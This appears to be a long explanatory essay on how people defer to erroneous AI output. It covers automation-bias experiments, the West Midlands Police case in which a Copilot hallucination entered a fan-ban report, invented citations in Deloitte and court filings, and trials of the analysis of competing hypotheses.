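Questions with known answers let researchers tell helpful influence from harmful influence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

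Some participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 79.8 percent of its wrong answers. They were also 11.7 points more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

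Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person delegates part of the task but still judges the result. But their data don't really show how much scrutiny people applied. They counted every wrong answer that someone followed as surrender, even if the person had worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The 79.8 percent also exaggerates the chatbot's influence, since people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot was repeating the most tempting mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

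On average, the chatbot still helped. If it is right a share *r* of the time and people rely on it as they did here, it does no harm overall when

r × 71.0 + (1 − r) × 31.5 = 45.8

which gives r ≈ 0.36. Any chatbot that is right more often than that would raise average accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The extra confidence is harder to defend. It didn't fall significantly as people received more wrong answers, so it would have given them little warning that something was amiss.

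One later experiment tested a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved only 12.1 percent of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20.4 percent without a limit. In another experiment, some people earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, about twice as often as the comparison group. Even so, they solved only 45.5 percent of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, compared with 64.2 percent of puzzles without it. Investigators often don't get that kind of feedback, because they may not learn what happened for years, if ever.

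### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors also lose accuracy when a model misleads them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

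Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3 percent. Both scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three sound cases, the loss in the other three was about twice the 11.6-point difference. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the model. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

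*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors a model made naturally. The researchers asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions, then let them revise after seeing answers, with cited sources, from a system called CORA. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

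Physicians were much more likely to be misled by CORA's mistakes when its citations seemed to support them. When a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the errors that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible.

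Trusting answers with good citations was still sensible. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of questions where most of the physicians rating it saw support in a source, and on 65.8 percent of the others. The physicians also made the opposite mistake fairly often, failing to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Collins's objection applies to part of this result because the researchers had made the product look reliable.

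| Study and participants | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Physicians in Pakistan | No such group | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | Not measured | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | Not measured | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | Not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |

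Wrong advice does less total damage when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists were misled into adopting the model's error in 12 readings, which is 0.2 percent of the total but one in ten of those where the model was wrong. The low overall rate does not reduce the risk for an investigator who has been given a wrong prediction.

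Some trials have found no influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, a computer program could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from notes by doctors who didn't. This comparison could miss a few seriously misled doctors, but it suggests that doctors don't routinely copy what they see. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people gave the same amounts to charity whether they were advised by a model, a person or no one. How much to give depends partly on values, which people may hold more firmly than guesses about facts.

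### Whether expertise and warnings protect

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Expertise probably helps most when a suggestion contradicts something the expert knows well. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were more likely to accept wrong answers if they trusted AI more or scored lower on a short reasoning test.

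Experts may also be worse than novices at noticing when something has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students the same houses with altered asking prices. The agents' valuations moved towards the asking price as much as the students' did. Some of this shift may have been reasonable, since asking prices usually carry information. But the students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

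Knowing about AI doesn't reliably help with this either. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT on questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. In another experiment, people wrote essays on disputed issues while a biased autocomplete tool suggested phrases, and their opinions shifted in the direction of the tool's bias. Neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards made a difference.

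Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy even when accompanied by a visual explanation. Telling analysts to be careful takes little effort and may help, but it can't be the main safeguard. Changing the order of work, for example by having analysts record a judgement before seeing the model's, at least makes the model's influence measurable.

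### Summaries that mislead without a false sentence

An analyst who reads a model's summary instead of the file can get the wrong impression even if every sentence is accurate. Suppose the file on the pump factory holds six independent reports. Three are twice as probable if bearings have run out, and three are twice as probable if the press has broken. Starting from even odds, the whole file leaves them even:

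2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1

Now suppose the summary includes all three reports that favour a shortage but only one that favours a breakdown. The odds on a shortage become 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4, a probability of 80 percent, even though the analyst has weighed everything in the summary correctly. This can happen without anyone telling the model which answer they prefer. The model might have kept the reports that came first in the file, or the ones that made the smoothest paragraph.

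UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test of this with product reviews. The models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5 percent of cases and tended to leave out nuances that appeared late in a text. The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or summaries. Of those who read summaries, 84 percent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 percent of those who read the originals.

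The researchers picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap reflects badly slanted summaries rather than typical ones. They also used small or older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models may well summarise more faithfully. On the other hand, anyone can check a summary of a product review in a minute, but few people will reread several hundred documents to check a one-page summary.

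Framing can also affect which questions seem worth asking. Requarth argues that a writer may reject every suggestion a model makes and still end up thinking about different problems. If a summary opens with "The factory's supply difficulties", the analyst may decide that the evidence for a bearing shortage is weak and then look into steel, castings and seals. If the real cause is a rival customer who bought all the pumps, the analyst could check every part without finding it.

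## How a model's error becomes an official finding

A model's misleading summary can do more damage once the analyst who reads it passes the error on, because later readers see a colleague's sentence and can't tell that a model produced it. In this process, called error laundering, people lose sight of the error's origin and come to treat it as an established finding.

### How a claim loses its origin

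Suppose a model tells the pump buyer's analyst that the factory's workers went on strike on 3 March, when no strike took place. The analyst is in a hurry and writes "Workers struck on 3 March" in a note to the purchasing team. The note doesn't mention the model, so readers have no reason to doubt this sentence more than the ones around it.

The head of purchasing reads the note and tells the board that the factory has had labour trouble. The board takes this more seriously than it would a junior analyst's remark, although the head of purchasing knows less about where the claim came from. A month later, an analyst at the firm's insurer finds the note and the board minutes, and writes that two sources confirm a strike.

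Nobody in this example lied. The first analyst could have caught the mistake by opening the model's source or phoning the union. To catch it, the insurer's analyst would have to ask the head of purchasing, who would have to ask the first analyst, who would have to remember one chatbot answer from a month earlier. The wording has probably also become firmer along the way, as it did in American reports based on Curveball.

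If the firm lets a model search its internal documents, the model can also repeat the error. Someone who asks whether there was a strike will get a yes, with a link to the analyst's note. The link works and the note does contain the sentence, so a reader who only checks that the citation exists will find nothing wrong.

### What double counting costs

Say the insurer's analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a strike, a probability of 20 percent. A report of a strike is 80 percent probable if there was one and 20 percent probable if there wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Two independent reports would then give

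1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

or odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If the second report merely repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the right answer is

1/4 × 4 = 1

or 50 percent. The mistake grows with each copy that the analyst counts. Three documents would seem to justify 94 percent and four would seem to justify 98 percent, while the correct figure stays at 50.

Usually the analyst doesn't know whether the second author copied the first or made a separate check. If the two are equally likely, the second report is worth much less than it seems. A copier would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, while a checker would report a strike 80 percent of the time if there was one and 20 percent of the time if there wasn't. Given the first report, the likelihood ratio of the second is therefore

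(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so the probability rises from 50 to 60 percent. A 50 percent chance that the second report was copied from the first removes two thirds of the increase that an independent report would have brought.

All these figures assume that the original report was evidence of a strike. If the model would have reported a strike whatever had happened at the factory, its claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should have stayed at 20 percent however many people repeated the claim.

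### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, passed on a model's error in much this way, and several official inquiries have since documented how. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The force advised the local safety advisory group, in which the city council, the police and other bodies consider an event's risks. On 16 October the group confirmed its advice that no Maccabi fans should attend. Bans on away fans are rare in Britain, and this one caused a national argument.

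The error was already several weeks old, according to Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable at the time. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. The intelligence manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, who noted it in the plan for the operation. On 17 September the intelligence manager also presented it at a meeting led by the gold commander, who sets the strategy.

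The safety advisory group received a written account of the false match only after it had advised the ban. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their information in a written report for a new meeting on 24 October. The silver commander's report dated the match to 9 November 2023 and stated it as fact.

Guildford then gave MPs two wrong explanations. On 1 December he told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the match came from "social media scraping", according to UK Parliament's transcript. When an MP suggested an AI search, he answered "No, not at all". On 6 January 2026 he said "We do not use AI" and explained that an officer had googled the fixture, according to the transcript of the second hearing. The force's football officer had run a Google search, but there had also been a Copilot search. The Google search may have made the denial easier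 to believe inside the force.

Guildford learned of Copilot's role on 9 January and wrote to the committee three days later to correct his evidence. By then, a police inspectorate was examining the case for the home secretary. On 14 January, its head reported in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that someone from the force had told inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from Copilot and was a hallucination.

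The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepted that Guildford, the force's most senior officer, had not misled the committee on purpose. It concluded that nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. Four months after the search, he had asked where the claim came from and received the wrong answer.

A phone call to London's Metropolitan Police could have exposed the error. Parallel Parliament's record of Commons debates, *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026), shows the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asking why nobody had rung the force to ask how the West Ham match had gone.

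The force also missed a useful clue before anyone searched the web. Officers had looked for Maccabi in a national football intelligence system and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that forces file reports there when something notable happens at a match. Maccabi had played in Britain, at Chelsea and Stoke, so the empty result was modest evidence that those visits had been quiet, but the officers treated it as a gap to fill.

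### Where the other errors came from

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and traced only one, the false match, to Copilot. The other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the Ajax match | Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
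| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
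| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder or the fans seem worse. If careless errors were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the trouble, all seven would exaggerate it only once in 128 times. That figure is rough, because Cooke didn't list every inaccuracy and the errors were hardly independent. But he too concluded that confirmation bias about the fans had influenced both the content of the police assessments and how strongly officers stated them. He found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers.

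Cooke also found that some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had not helped prepare the report. Proper checks might well have caught the exaggerations about Amsterdam, since the force had the official Dutch reports. They might not have caught the false match, because the force's own intelligence manager had supplied it.

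The Home Affairs Committee reported in February that it had seen confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers later repeated these claims to the safety advisory group and to MPs. Some were already in a letter that the gold commander sent to the group on 10 October, six days before it confirmed the ban. The commander put the Dutch deployment at 2,000 officers and described organised disorder aimed at Muslim communities, in which "people were thrown into the river". The committee didn't specify which of these claims came from Copilot.

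Guildford had told MPs that these claims came from Dutch commanders, in an online meeting with one of his chief inspectors on 1 October. The Dutch police dispute much of this account. Nobody recorded the meeting. The chief inspector turned his handwritten notes into an email on 9 October and did not keep the notes, which might have shown where the claim about the river came from. It could have come from Copilot, from a misunderstanding of what the Dutch officers said, or from both, if someone who had read it in one place thought they recognised it in the other.

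MPs asked Guildford in December what he had done to check the chief inspector's account, beyond talking to him. He said he had also spoken to the silver and gold commanders. But both commanders had heard about the meeting from the chief inspector, so their accounts depended on his memory of one conversation.

The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, then told MPs he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence. The errors also reached the public. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report. Anyone who compared the interviews with the leaked report would have found that they agreed.

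### Whether the ban depended on the AI error

The ban would almost certainly have gone ahead without the false match. When the intelligence manager briefed commanders about the match on 17 September, the force was still planning to receive Maccabi's fans. Roberts, who had reviewed the operation, told MPs that the "tipping point" was the conversation with the Dutch police two weeks later. The sentence about West Ham that Cooke quotes doesn't mention any trouble at the match, so it was barely evidence about the fans. Guildford told MPs that the error had "no material impact" on the report. That is fair about the ban, but the invented match also showed that nobody had checked even the report's simplest facts.

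The possible influence of Copilot's claims about Amsterdam is harder to dismiss. After members of the group challenged the idea of a ban, the chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander wrote the letter of 10 October in response. A weaker letter might have led to more challenge. But Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefing on 16 October and found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. He added that the errors would still have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend.

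The force also had other reasons for concern. It had high-confidence intelligence about tension in Birmingham, including a call for people to "arm themselves" before the match, and there had been serious disorder when fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw visited in 2023. The police delegation, which was unusually large and senior, would probably have given the group much the same recommendation without anything from Copilot. The committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation with too little challenge.

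The AI errors could most clearly have affected the decision on 24 October, when the group met to reconsider the ban using the written report. By then the force had defended its position in public, and the false match was one line in a document of eight or nine pages. An accurate report might have changed the result, but it would have had to leave out the human exaggerations as well as the AI errors.

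Later summaries oversimplify the connection between Copilot and the ban. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1400* states in its title that the police reportedly relied on erroneous Copilot intelligence in the ban decision, and it dates the incident to 24 October, eight days after the group confirmed the ban. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said the report of 24 October had "underpinned the decision". Both descriptions have some basis, because the group did reconsider the ban on 24 October. But someone who read only these two pages would probably conclude that a hallucination got the fans banned, and might count the pages as two sources for that claim.

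In its update, the IOPC announced investigations into the conduct of five people, including Guildford, who had retired in January. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. These allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

The JC reported that the new acting chief constable suspended the use of Copilot. If the suspension had been in force in September, it would have prevented the false match and perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam, but it wouldn't have stopped officers from describing one assault as several.

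### Invented sources in consultancy and law

Consultants have also put invented material into official documents. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report on the welfare system, for which it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000. The report contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem and alerted the media, as Newsday (2025) reported.

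The department replaced the report in October. The new version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Only the new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The company refunded a little over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22 percent of the original contract.

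Deloitte maintained that the corrections to its Australian report did not affect the findings or recommendations, according to a Fortune (2025) article about a second case of apparently invented research, in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada. Even if Deloitte is right about the corrections, its claim is awkward. Either the missing papers had supported the findings, in which case removing them should have made readers less confident, or they hadn't, and the first version had made the findings look better supported than they were. Deloitte may have had genuine sources for the same points, but it could have cited those in July.

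Unlike in the Birmingham case, an outsider could check the Australian report. Rudge knew the field and could look up each reference, whereas the safety advisory group in Birmingham received a police report that drew partly on confidential intelligence. Even so, the references to invented papers stayed on a government website for more than two months. Anyone who copied one into another document then could have cited a government publication as the source, and the correction wouldn't have reached their readers.

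Most investigators have no opponent with a reason to look up every source they cite, but lawyers usually do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got a yes, which amounts to counting the same source twice. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

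The closest thing to a systematic count is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, which had passed 500 entries by late 2025. Such a list can show that the problem is widespread, but it can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text or how many invented citations the courts missed. Even a partial count like this would be hard to make for police and intelligence reports, which outsiders rarely see.

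### Why faulty inference is harder to trace

The false match and the court quotation were invented. An error of inference instead draws a wrong conclusion from real events, and the figure of 500 to 600 fans seems to be an example. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had studied the Dutch reports, and he told MPs that the number came from adding two separate groups together. One was 50 to 70 fans involved in a clash with taxi drivers, and the other was about 400 Israeli fans in a casino, whom the police protected from a crowd waiting to ambush them.

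The numbers in Mann's explanation don't quite add up, because 400 and 70 make 470. Someone may have rounded up or added others. But if he is broadly right, several hundred intended targets were counted among the attackers. Both groups existed, so an officer who checked whether 400 Israeli fans had been in the city centre would have found that they had.

A quick check therefore works much better on an invented fact. Suppose the Metropolitan Police would find a record of the West Ham match 99 percent of the time if it had taken place, and would wrongly report one 1 percent of the time if it hadn't. If they found nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of the match being invented would be

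0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99

Suppose an officer checks the claim about the river by asking whether anyone ended up in the water in Amsterdam. The answer is yes whether Maccabi fans threw someone in or someone threw a Maccabi fan in, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, but the officer feels that the claim has passed a test. To expose the error, the officer would have to ask who threw whom, which requires already suspecting that the report had it backwards.

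People also defend inferences for longer, because they can present them as expert judgement. Guildford admitted on 1 December that the West Ham match was wrong, but he defended the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption" about the number needed over three or four days, and did so again in January. The silver commander may have reached the figure this way, since 1,200 officers a day for four days makes 4,800, or it may be the Paris figure that the Dutch police remember mentioning. But in the report, the police gave the number as the size of an actual deployment, so readers couldn't tell there was an assumption to question.

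Language models also make errors of inference, and links to sources give less protection against these. A model might read that the pump factory cut its night shift in February and that a bearing maker delivered late that month, then write that the factory cut the shift because of the late delivery. Both links would open real documents that report these events, but neither document would connect them. If the analyst copies the sentence, rules on disclosing AI use might reveal that a model wrote it, but someone would still have to reread both documents to find the error.

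When a model contributes a judgement, there may be no false sentence to find. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that a senior officer in Derbyshire is under investigation for alleged gross misconduct involving Copilot and decisions in criminal cases. The allegation is unproven. But if a detective did ask a model whether to pursue a suspect and followed its advice, a reviewer could confirm every fact in the case file and still not learn that the decision had come from the model.

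## The analysis of competing hypotheses and what trials of it found

Investigators can make their judgements easier to trace by writing out their reasoning in a fixed form. Intelligence services do this with structured analytic techniques, procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The best known is Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates every piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a table. A language model can now fill in such a table within minutes, so it matters whether the procedure helped when people did it by hand.

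These techniques were optional for years. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), this changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. The American law of 2004 on alternative analysis made the techniques a requirement, and Britain and other countries made similar reforms. Most agencies adopted them because they looked sensible, and few people tested them. An American government handbook from 2009 calls ACH "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cites no evidence. Two of the paper's authors, who had worked with people who teach these methods, often heard that analysts had nothing to lose by using them.

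### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer wanted to stop analysts from settling on the first answer that the evidence seems to support. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
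3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then work along each row, rating how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and draw a tentative conclusion, trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if the few most important items were wrong or misleading.
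7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

The pump buyer's analyst might produce the matrix below, using a common scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The last row sums only the negative ratings.

| Evidence | Bearing shortage | Broken press | Rival customer |
|---|---|---|---|
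| Trucks stand idle in the yard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The purchasing manager is ringing other bearing makers | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| The press maker has had no service call | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Electricity use hasn't fallen | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Inconsistency score | −1 | −4 | 0 |

The idle trucks fit all three hypotheses equally well, so the analyst removes that evidence at step 4. The rival customer hypothesis then ranks first because no evidence counts against it. At step 6 the analyst might wonder whether the electricity figure comes from the wrong month. Without that figure, the rival customer and the bearing shortage tie at 0, so the analyst should check it before anything else.

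Heuer also distinguishes hypotheses that lack support from those that the evidence contradicts. An analyst who has no evidence of a rival customer should keep that explanation on the list until some evidence counts against it.

### Problems with the scoring

Mandel and colleagues give an example in which the score goes badly wrong. Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only negative ratings count, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. ACH ranks B first, even though four of the five items fit A very well and B explains almost nothing.

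Likelihood ratios show how much this throws away. Suppose the ratings 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that the evidence is 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent probable under the hypothesis. If the items are independent, the likelihood ratio for A against B is

(0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 5.3

so from even odds, A becomes more than five times as probable as B. Other percentages would give other results, but ACH ignores the four ratios that favour A whatever their size. It also rewards vagueness. "The factory has some private arrangement" predicts so little that hardly any evidence could be inconsistent with it.

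The scoring rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting hypotheses, but Mandel and colleagues think it misapplies his idea. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but intelligence hypotheses usually concern particular events, and one conflicting report rarely refutes them.

ACH has no step for considering base rates, meaning how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence. An analyst could list "old presses often break" as an item at step 2, but the procedure doesn't require it.

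"Consistent" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. The first two differ because a broken press makes idle trucks nearly certain, but trucks can be idle for other reasons. Heuer suggests an optional refinement in which the analyst fills each cell with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. An analyst who did this and also started from prior probabilities could apply Bayes' theorem and wouldn't need the inconsistency score.

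Even analysts who agree about the evidence can get different rankings. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three count more heavily against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a score of −5. The first uses −2 freely and gives B three of them, or −6, so A comes out ahead. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which produces a tie. The third rarely uses −2 and gives B a score of −3, which puts B ahead. (Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, state the first and third results the wrong way round, but their point about thresholds holds.)

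ACH users may also count overlapping evidence more than once. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. In the pump case, three news stories copied from one union denial would take up three rows and count against the strike hypothesis three times instead of once.

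Supporters of ACH can reply that it is meant to rank hypotheses, not to calculate their probabilities. Heuer called the count of minuses a rough ranking and warned, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also valued the matrix as an audit trail. A colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the cell they dispute, which they can't do if the reasoning isn't written down. Researchers have data on both defences.

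### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, into two equal groups. One group had just received training in ACH and had to use it. The other could use any method and received the training after the experiment.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. The analysts had 12 clues, such as the man's age and language, and knew how common each feature was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90 percent of the Conda and Dengo but only 10 percent of the Acanda and Bango. If the clues are independent within each tribe, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that he was Conda is 46 percent, Dengo 31 percent, Bango 15 percent and Acanda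 8 percent.

The base rates matter a lot. If the four tribes were equally common, the same clues would make the Acanda the most likely tribe at 36 percent, followed by the Conda at 33 percent.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) later examined the written working of the same 50 analysts. The two papers therefore report one trial, and the table combines their results.

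| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 1 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The error is the average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one (the mean absolute error). The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely, but the trial doesn't prove any harm. Mandel and colleagues make the stronger claim that analysts did better without ACH.

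Both groups did poorly. Someone who ignored all the clues and gave each tribe 25 percent would have had an error of

(0.17 + 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.06) ÷ 4 = 0.135

which is better than either group's average. Much of the trouble was that the analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 1. When they judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 1. People tend to give a set of possibilities more probability in total when they judge each one separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. ACH makes analysts consider each hypothesis separately but never makes them check the total.

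ACH clearly helped analysts recognise which clues were useful. Mandel and colleagues measured a clue's usefulness by how much knowing it should improve the chance of picking the right tribe. In the ACH group, however, people who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them poorly, while in the other group they were noticeably more accurate. The researchers suspect that ACH focuses analysts on individual items of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the items. They had not predicted this result and want others to repeat the test.

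Most of the ACH group broke the method's central rule, which is to rely only on inconsistent evidence. Just 5 of the 25 followed it, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. A supporter of ACH could fairly object that the trial didn't test the real method, but an agency would also struggle to get analysts to follow the rule, and counting both sides is better anyway. The comparison group had some guidance too. Its instructions were to consider every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic clues and explain why the alternatives failed, and 14 of its members drew a matrix with the hypotheses across the top. The trial therefore compared the full procedure with a lighter version of some of the same ideas.

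The results give little support to the defence that ACH is good for ranking, because the two groups' rankings were about equally poor and ACH users produced many more ties. The audit trail was also flawed, because for 9 of the 25 ACH users the final conclusion didn't match the judgements in their own revised matrix. In the other group, the conclusion matched the working for all 16 people whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could compare. A reviewer who relied on those nine matrices would have followed reasoning that led to a different conclusion from the analyst's. Heuer advises analysts in this situation to go back and add whatever is missing from the matrix.

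The tribal task was also much tidier than an investigation. It supplied all the hypotheses and evidence, so it couldn't show any benefit from ACH's first step, which is to think of more explanations. The researchers reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. That argument is convincing for the scoring rule but less so for the search for hypotheses, because people can overlook far more when a problem is unclear.

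### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tested whether arithmetic could improve the analysts' answers after they had given them. The first correction, coherentization, replaces a set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability with the nearest set that obeys them. Suppose an analyst gives four exclusive possibilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The nearest valid set comes from taking the same amount off each:

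(1.2 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.05

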